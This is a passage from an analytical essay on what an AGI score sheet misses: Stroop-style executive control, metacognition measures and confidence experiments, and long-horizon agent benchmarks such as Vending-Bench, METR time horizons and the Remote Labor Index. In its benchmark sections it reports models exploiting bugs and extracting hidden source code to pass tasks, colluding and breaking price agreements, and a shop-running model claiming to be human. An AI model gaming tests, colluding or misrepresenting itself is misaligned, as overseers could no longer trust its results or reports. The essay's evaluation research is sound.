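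In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025), Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave language models the Stroop test, showing them lists of colour words in coloured letters and asking them to name the colours of the letters. With short lists, the models, much like people, were less accurate when the word and the colour clashed. As the lists grew longer, accuracy on the clashing words fell towards chance. They could still read the words almost perfectly and name the colours when the two matched.

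These models clearly had a reading habit to suppress, which answers one doubt about using the Stroop test on machines. They also understood the instruction, since they could follow it on a short list. But they couldn't keep overriding this strong habit as the list went on, although the instruction was still in their input.

The results show that one model family can do well on one executive test and badly on another, but they don't establish a permanent limit. The models in both experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well handle longer lists.

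### Why the human overlap may not hold for machines

The calculation that explained the patients' card sorting needed a value for *r*, which Roca and colleagues got from people. This correlation probably has a physical cause. Duncan and his colleagues think that the regions Woolgar and colleagues identified hold a temporary model of the current task, including its rules and the relevant facts, and that people use this model for almost any unfamiliar task. If so, an injury to those regions would impair performance on both matrix problems and card sorting, so a test of one would be a fair guide to the other, in patients and healthy people alike.

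A language model might also have shared machinery of this kind, but the human correlation can't show whether it does. Training a model on thousands of matrix problems might not improve its ability to drop a rule that has stopped working. Burnell and colleagues warn that some features of human cognition may not matter in artificial systems, and that these systems may have processes people lack.

Even in people, the overlap was weakest for tasks like the Hotel Task, so those tasks most need direct testing. A model could do much better on them than a patient without reasoning any better. A programmer can add a timer that interrupts the model every three minutes and lists the jobs it hasn't started. The timer would supply what Shallice and Burgess's patients lacked, and the model might then divide its time almost perfectly.

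Whether the system deserves credit for the good score depends on where the reminder comes from. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing an AI system as a whole, including any tools built into it. By that standard, a built-in timer counts as part of the system's executive control, much as a person's habit of checking the clock does. A reminder typed in by the user should not count, because it was the user who remembered to switch.

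## Metacognition, or knowing when one is wrong

In card-sorting tests, the examiner points out every mistake. Outside the test, people usually have to notice their own mistakes, and a person who doesn't notice that a rule has stopped working has no reason to drop it, however good their executive control.

### Knowledge, monitoring and control

Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into knowledge, monitoring and control. A member of a pub quiz team who knows that she is weak on sport has metacognitive knowledge. When a question about a tennis champion comes up, a name occurs to her, but she is monitoring her own thinking and has a feeling that it's wrong. She exercises control by keeping the name to herself and letting a teammate answer.

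A person can have one of these abilities without the others. She might know that she is weak on sport but be unable to tell which of her answers about it are wrong. Or she might sense that an answer is wrong and blurt it out anyway.

### Three systems with the same mark

To measure monitoring, researchers usually ask for an answer and then for a confidence rating, such as 80%. They check the ratings for calibration and discrimination. Ratings are calibrated when they match accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, also called metacognitive sensitivity, means giving higher ratings to right answers than to wrong ones.

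The Brier score combines the two:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

*N* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i* (from 0 to 1), and *o*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

Suppose that three systems each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly.

| System | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Brier score | Average calibration error | Chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one (ties count as half) |
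|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 points | 50% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 0.034 | 16 points | 100% |
| C | 99% | 99% | 0.294 | 29 points | 50% |

For system B, the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.034. B is less well calibrated than A, because all of its 90% answers are right and all of its 30% answers are wrong. But B is far more useful, because someone who checks only the answers it rates below 50% will find all 30 mistakes in 30 checks. With A or C, they would have to check all 100 answers to be sure of finding every mistake.

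An engineer can repair a system's calibration from outside. After a trial run, she could relabel C's 99% as 70%, which would lower its Brier score to 0.21. Relabelling B's ratings as 100% and 0% would give it a perfect score of zero. But discrimination has to come from the system itself. A and C each give every answer the same rating, so no relabelling would help anyone find their mistakes.

A knowledge test would give all three systems 70 out of 100.

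### Allowing for skill at the task

Discrimination is hard to compare between systems that differ in skill. A skilled system errs mostly on borderline cases, which are easy to flag as doubtful, while an unskilled one also errs on cases that seemed clear. The skilled system's confidence will therefore tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better, even if the system is no better at monitoring itself.

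Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"). It builds on d′, which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart. If the task is to say whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of written sentences that the system correctly calls written, and *F* is the share of spoken sentences that it wrongly calls written. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A system with *H* = 84% and *F* = 16% has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

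Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the system actually gave. An ideal observer is one that uses all the evidence behind its answers when it rates them. Dividing one measure by the other gives the M-ratio:

$$M\text{-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If the system with a d′ of 2 gives ratings only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. Ratios above 1 are possible, for example if someone gets more evidence after answering.

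The correction can be large. Under the usual assumptions, an ideal observer is more confident in a right answer than a wrong one about 66% of the time if its d′ is 1, and about 90% of the time if its d′ is 3. Both observers monitor themselves perfectly, so each has an M-ratio of 1.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been removed. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the ratings carried a good deal of information but always less than the ideal. Uncorrected discrimination closely followed d′, with a correlation of 0.9. Mistral's model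 had lower uncorrected discrimination on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek's had on the positive-or-negative task, but a higher M-ratio.

Meta-d′ was designed for tasks with two possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) treats the M-ratio as undefined for open-ended questions, and instead estimates how much information a model's confidence gives about whether its answer is right. Across four models and 224,000 trials, this amount varied by a factor of almost two, and accuracy did not predict it. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the more accurate models monitored themselves less well, but that result disappeared when the answers were re-marked, because the original marking method was biased by answer length. In a study of metacognition, a marking error changes both the accuracy score and the apparent quality of the confidence ratings.

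### Metacognition and intelligence in people

The evidence suggests that reasoning scores only weakly predict how well people know when they are wrong. Ohtani and Hisasaka (2018) combined 149 samples from 118 articles and found that metacognition correlated weakly with intelligence. Metacognition also predicted academic performance after they controlled for intelligence, so the two are not the same ability.

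However, the correlations depended on how researchers had measured metacognition, and some of the measures are poor. Questionnaires are popular because they are easy to give, but they only record people's opinions of their own monitoring. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people answered one such questionnaire consistently (reliability 0.86), but those who rated themselves as better monitors were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test. The questionnaire scores were unrelated to the study's measures based on signal detection, the theory behind d′. *Metacognition*, a review of neuroscience and education research, also notes that questionnaires are only weakly related to school achievement, while methods in which pupils think aloud as they work are strongly related to it. A weak correlation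 between intelligence and a bad measure of metacognition therefore isn't strong evidence that intelligence and metacognition are separate.

Lazar Stankov, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, and his colleagues used a better method, asking people how sure they were immediately after each question on an ordinary ability test. *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* (Stankov, 2018) reports that across five intelligence tests given this way, confidence ratings formed a factor separate from accuracy. People who were sure of their answers on one test tended to be sure on the others.

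According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, ratings of this kind account for up to half of the variance in performance, a correlation of about 0.7. By comparison, Stankov puts the highest correlations between intelligence and any of the five main personality traits at about 0.3.

But a confidence factor differs from a monitoring factor. *Confidence—More a Personality or Ability Trait?* describes the confidence factor as reflecting people's habitual way of judging how accurate they are. Someone who was 99% sure of every answer, like system C, would score near the top on it without being able to spot a single mistake. To find a monitoring factor, researchers would have to measure how well each person's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on several tests, then check whether those scores correlate.

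Standard intelligence tests don't record how sure people are of their answers, so analysing the scores can't produce either kind of factor. This makes metacognition a better candidate for a real omission from CHC theory than card sorting, since researchers who analysed card-sorting scores found that they fitted under existing abilities.

### Letting a model decline to answer

Confidence ratings are also harder to interpret when the test-taker is a language model. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, points out that these models learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of their own thoughts. A model could write "I'm not sure about this one" because people often write that about such questions, without any internal sign of doubt. Researchers who study animals can't ask for ratings, so they let the animal skip trials and check whether it skips the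 ones it would have failed.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar choice in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned SimpleQA, the factual questions that the AGI score sheet uses to test for hallucination, into a multiple-choice test with four options. For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. In the first phase, the models had to answer all 1,000 questions, and the researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. In the second phase, the models could decline to answer.

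These are the results for GPT-4o, with a calculation of what would have happened if it had declined the same number of questions at random:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| Could decline | 300 | 134 | 566 |
| Declining at random (expected) | 276 | 158 | 566 |

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. So GPT-4o seemed to use its confidence, but its choices were only slightly better than random. By declining, it avoided 229 wrong answers but also lost 337 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

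The weakness seems to have been more in control than in monitoring. On a separate set of questions from the same source, GPT-4o's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 90% of the time. If it had answered only the 434 questions it was most confident about, it would probably have got roughly nine in ten right instead of seven in ten. The instructions may be partly to blame, since they falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and advised the model to be "safe".

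In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed a model's confidence directly. They recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, on 25 questions where its confidence was high and 25 where it was low. They then took the difference between the average activity on the two sets and added it to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 new questions. Gemma declined 28% of the questions without this change, 66.5% with the largest shift towards low confidence, and 7% with the largest shift towards high confidence.

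This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, but it's less clear what the pattern represents. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of declining, so the pattern might represent willingness to answer as much as belief that the answer is right. Gemma could also act consistently on its confidence and still be confident in wrong answers, because its confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 62% of the time.

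In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models how sure they had to be before answering, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to decline as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. The original instructions had little effect on Gemma, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it decline most often at the 100% threshold. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The results therefore show that several models can use confidence this way under suitable instructions, but they don't show that models generally do.

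### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman's Delegate Game tests metacognition through a team quiz. A model first takes a test on its own. In the game, it sees how a fictional teammate did on 50 other questions. For each question that follows, it chooses whether to answer or pass the question to the teammate. The aim is for the pair to get as many questions right as possible. A model that knows when it is wrong should pass the teammate the questions it failed in the first test.

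Ackerman tried this on models released between early 2024 and August 2025, using graduate-level science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. He calculated the correlation between whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly and whether it chose to answer it, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many models showed a correlation reliably above zero, and newer ones tended to do better. The highest correlation for any model on any set of questions was 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

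Correctness may be a demanding standard for judging a model's decisions to answer or delegate, because a model can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman compared those decisions with how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the options, the best correlation was nearly 0.5. Some of the shortfall also came from reluctance to delegate. OpenAI's models in particular tended to answer questions themselves even when the teammate was more likely to be right.

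A quiz team should outscore its best member if the members know when to defer to each other. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, beating the better of the two players by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Most of the models scored well below what the better player would have scored alone.

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions without being asked, and the explanations support Ackerman's distrust of self-report. One gave the model's score on the earlier questions as 22% correct, others gave it as 64%, and one stated that the model didn't have its own score.

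Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, tested whether a model can predict what it would say. Ackerman showed the model a question from the first test and said that its earlier answer had been wrong, whether or not it had been, without revealing that answer. To give a different answer, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In a comparison version, Ackerman said only that the response had been "lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told that they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. The models that did well here were not always those that did well at delegating, so knowing whether one can answer and knowing what one would answer may be separate skills.

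### Knowing oneself or knowing which questions are hard

A model can decline questions it would get wrong without monitoring itself. Suppose it has learned from its training text that people often get the dates of obscure awards wrong, so it declines questions about them. Because it doesn't know those dates either, it appears to recognize its own ignorance, but someone who had never seen the model could choose the same questions to decline just by reading them.

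Researchers in both experiments tried to rule this out. Kumaran and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty by having GPT-4o answer it 20 times with the options in different orders. Difficulty added little to their predictions once they knew the model's confidence on a particular attempt. Ackerman controlled for topic, type of answer, length, experts' difficulty ratings where available and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The correlations of up to 0.3 are those left after these controls.

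Ackerman acknowledges that the controls reduce the problem but can't eliminate it, because a model may be using signs of difficulty that nobody thought to measure. The models certainly relied on the signs that were measured, which together often predicted delegation as well as the model's own record did, or better. Some of these signs were misleading. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

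Some learned knowledge counts as metacognition, such as a model's knowledge that it, in particular, is bad at chemistry, or a woman's knowledge that she is weak on sport. But knowing it is bad at chemistry wouldn't help the model tell which of two equally hard chemistry questions it had got wrong, which takes monitoring.

A cleaner test would use two models with the same overall score but different gaps in their knowledge. Researchers could select questions that only one model can answer, and allow both to decline to answer. Models that relied only on general knowledge of which questions are hard would decline the same ones. If each model instead declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong, it would have to be using information about itself.

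### Why a low hallucination rate isn't enough

The 4% for avoiding hallucination is the closest the AGI score sheet comes to testing monitoring. Servajean and Servajean describe a hallucination as partly a metacognitive error, because the model presents a wrong answer as certain. But a system's hallucination rate can fall because it knows more, because it better judges which questions to decline, or because it declines more questions overall.

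Imagine three more systems, each taking a test of 100 questions:

| System | Right answers if it has to answer everything | Questions declined when allowed | Right answers given | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 96 | 0 | 96 | 4 |
| E | 60 | 36, all of which it would have got wrong | 60 | 4 |
| F | 60 | 90, chosen at random | 6 | 4 |

Systems D, E and F each give a wrong answer to 4% of the questions. D has extensive knowledge and has shown no sign of doubt. E has much less knowledge but identifies most of the gaps. F avoids mistakes mainly by refusing to answer.

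Counting mistakes as a share of the questions attempted would expose F by raising its error rate to 40%. But it would also make E look worse than D (6% against 4%), although E is the only one of the three that has shown any metacognition. When GPT-4o could decline to answer, its wrong answers fell from 36% of all questions to 13%, although its knowledge stayed the same. Declining at random would have cut them to about 16%.

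To separate knowledge from monitoring, a tester has to ask every question twice, once requiring an answer and once allowing the system to decline. If the system would have failed most of the questions it declined and passed most of those it answered, it can probably tell which questions it is able to answer. Even this test would reveal little about D, because D made only four mistakes, too few to show whether it can recognise them. The tester would need to give D harder questions, until it failed perhaps a third of them, and then see which ones it declined.

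## Long-horizon planning and agency in tasks of hours or months

In a long project, later steps depend on earlier ones, so one unnoticed mistake can ruin the rest, whereas a mistake on one quiz question loses a point but doesn't affect the next question. GPT-5 earned the planning point on the AGI score sheet, but making a trip involves much more than writing an itinerary. The traveller also has to carry out the plan by booking the flights and hotels, notice when a confirmation gives the wrong date, and plan again if a flight is cancelled.

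### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a job has *n* steps, that a system gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the job. The system's chance of finishing is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

It would be hard to tell these two systems apart with a test of single steps. Out of 100 separate questions, the first would typically get 99 right and the second all 100. Yet the second system can do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

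Many mistakes can be repaired if the system notices them in time. If it catches and repairs a share *c* of its mistakes, the formula becomes

$$P = \left[1-(1-p)(1-c)\right]^{n}$$

When *c* is 90%, the first system's chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, and the second's rises from 90% to 99%. A system that checks its work well can therefore match one that makes a tenth as many mistakes. But some mistakes cannot be undone, such as paying a fraudulent supplier, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

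*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) is an extreme demonstration of error correction. Language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. The researchers supplied the method, asked for one move at a time and had the models vote on each move. The finished solution contained no mistakes. The researchers' software kept the job going, so the models didn't have to.

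### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, tests whether a language model can keep working on a task over a long period. The model runs a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It looks for products, emails wholesalers, waits for deliveries, has a helper program stock the machine, and sets prices. Each of these tasks is easy, but the model has to decide for itself what to do next. The score is the business's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

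The simulation has to run for a long time because a seller's decisions affect inventory and cash long afterwards, as *AutoVend* (2026) points out in introducing a newer test of this kind. A model that buys too many crisps in March may not be able to afford cold drinks in June.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original test, averaging $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the job made $844. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In that run, the model told its helper to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet. When this failed, it announced that it was closing the business. The simulation kept charging it $2 a day, and it tried to report the charges to the FBI.

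Every model had runs in which it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or went off on long tangents, and it rarely recovered. The gap between a model's best and worst runs is better evidence about execution than its average result, which also depends on how well it bargains and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually made a profit, so it clearly had the skills to make one.

Andon Labs made the job harder in a second version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance averaged across five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the software drops older text once the model's input reaches 69,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The model can write itself notes and reminders, but it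 has to do so unprompted.

When the second version came out in November 2025, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 a few months later. Both amounts are well above the starting $500 but far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn.

In a later version of the simulation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because a model's income now depended on its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Its balance alone can't show whether it forgot the agreement or broke it deliberately.

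Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. In 2025 Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its office lunchroom, and it lost money. Employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The shop did better in a second phase, with newer models and better tools. Anthropic partly credited a procedure that made the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. As with the voting on the Towers of Hanoi, people had built part of the error correction into the system.

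### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The system's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

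A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours, not to how long a system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two days might take an agent an afternoon. A 16-hour horizon is therefore poor evidence that an agent could look after a project for a month. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because different people could do them separately. METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

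In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is at least four and a half times as long, though a correction to METR's method in between lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. The planning item on the AGI score sheet can't reflect this gain, because GPT-5 had already earned the item's only point.

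### Testing a constant failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that AI agents might fail at a roughly constant rate per minute of human time, much as radioactive atoms decay. This is the step arithmetic again, with minutes in place of steps. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

*P* is 80% when *t* is about 0.32 times *h* (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 ≈ 0.32), so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

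| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Reported 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | About 4 h |

The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's original set of tasks, which is why the GPT-5 figure differs from the 214 minutes above. LessWrong user tdo (2025) relays both GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform*. The four-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

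All three models fall short of the prediction, Claude Opus 4.5 by the most. At a constant failure rate, it would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks, not 80%. But METR's 95% confidence interval for its 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The lower end would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the estimated 27, so this comparison alone can't rule out a constant failure rate.

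GPT-5's repeated attempts at the same tasks are better evidence. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If its failures happened randomly at a constant rate, it would succeed about half the time on each of these tasks. With six attempts at each, it would always succeed or always fail on only about one task in twenty.

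Many of GPT-5's failures therefore probably came from something about particular tasks that made it fail every time, such as a technique it couldn't use, rather than from slips that could have happened anywhere. A time horizon measures skill at the individual steps as well as the ability to string them together, so it can grow because a model has become better at programming.

*Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks in the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the chance of failure per hour of task length were constant, doubling the length would have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%. The type of work made more difference than its length, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models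 to users.

### Limits of the horizon

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The uncertainty was already large below that point. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect very different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from a horizon of 30 minutes to five hours therefore took a much larger gain in ability than going from three minutes to 30. Between two and 30 minutes, a small change in ability can move a horizon a long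 way, and the 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both lie in this range.

Cheating has also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. An agent that looks up the answer may be pursuing its goal effectively, but it hasn't shown that it can do the task.

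The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. People at work usually know the project and their colleagues, whereas METR compares its agents with someone more like a new hire. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

Naam argues that for these reasons the horizons badly overstate what AI systems can do at work. He estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark horizons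 three or four times too long.

METR has since broadened its tests. Its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR had models design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

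Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, got a similarly mixed result from testing six models on office tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of complete, real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. Hendrycks is an author of both this test and the AGI definition. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI.

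The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. People then compare that work with what the professional produced for the same brief.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5, which scored 57% on the AGI definition with full marks for planning, succeeded on 1.7%, or about four projects, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best rate had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. The professional still did better on about five projects in six.

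A rough calculation suggests that the length of the projects doesn't explain all these failures. With a 50% horizon of 214 minutes and a constant failure rate, GPT-5 would complete an 11.5-hour task about 11% of the time, several times its actual rate. Many of the projects call for 3D models, drawings or sound, at which language models were much weaker than at code, so an agent might organise the work perfectly and still deliver a badly drawn logo. The index is good evidence that passing the planning item doesn't enable a model to deliver whole projects, but we can't tell from it how many of the failures were failures of execution.

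A high score also would not mean that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained. The agent in the test gets the complete brief at the start, whereas a real client may change the brief halfway through, stop replying for two weeks, or make a vague request such as a "warmer" blue.

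### Whether reasoning and memory are enough

A defender of the AGI score sheet could accept all these results and still deny that the sheet is missing anything. A long job might just be a series of short problems plus a record of what has happened so far, and the sheet already gives 40% of its points to reasoning and memory. On this view, GPT-5 failed at long jobs because of its zero for memory storage and its gaps in reasoning, and a system with full marks would succeed.

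Some of the evidence supports this. GPT-5 tends to fail the same tasks every time, which suggests that it lacks particular skills more than persistence. The Vending-Bench results fit less well. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when the models broke down and when their context windows filled up, so the breakdowns probably didn't come from running out of memory. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) likewise says that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

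In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Most models almost always got the first step right but made more mistakes as the task went on. Larger models stayed accurate for longer.

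The researchers then varied the number of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. Text length therefore couldn't explain the whole decline, and the step arithmetic's assumption that steps are independent was wrong for these models.

Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but having them reason step by step before answering largely did. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single response. So a model can fail at execution even when it has the plan and all the facts. This counts against the objection, but better reasoning seems to fix at least this simple kind of failure. Adding up numbers also differs greatly from running a business, where the model has to decide the next step.

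A more direct test would have the same agent do the same long job under three conditions: without help, with an expert's plan, and with both the plan and a complete, accurate log of the work so far. If the agent still failed with the plan and the log, poor planning or memory could hardly be the reason.

In people, reasoning and memory don't seem to be enough, as Shallice and Burgess's patients showed in the shopping street. Healthy people also differ in how reliably they finish what they start, which psychologists measure as part of the personality trait conscientiousness. In a 2009 review of studies of personality and academic performance, Arthur Poropat found that conscientious students tended to get better marks, largely independently of their intelligence. Because CHC theory is a taxonomy of abilities, it leaves this trait out. An employer can give an applicant a personality questionnaire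 as well as an ability test, but the AGI score sheet includes only abilities.

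## Open-ended goal pursuit in games without instructions

Conscientiousness helps a worker finish a job, but someone must first decide which jobs are worth starting. Tests of long jobs don't measure that decision because they supply the goal. Each project in the Remote Labor Index came with a client's brief, and the models in Vending-Bench were told to run a business.

Ability tests also don't measure whether someone can find a goal worth pursuing, because an examiner needs some idea of a good answer to mark one, and that idea already includes a goal. Suppose a tester watches children in a shed full of scrap wood and awards points for a raft that floats. A child who abandons her raft and builds an excellent den gets no points. If the tester instead awards points for building anything, a child who nails two planks together passes too. Neither way of marking shows whether a child can find a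 goal worth pursuing.

An examiner can partly test open-ended goal pursuit by setting a goal and keeping it secret. The test-taker then has to infer the goal, and the examiner can still mark the result.

### Finding out what counts as winning

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 puzzle games. François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the foundation, designed the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones combine what the player has learned.

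The instructions to AI models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains how to reply but not what counts as winning.

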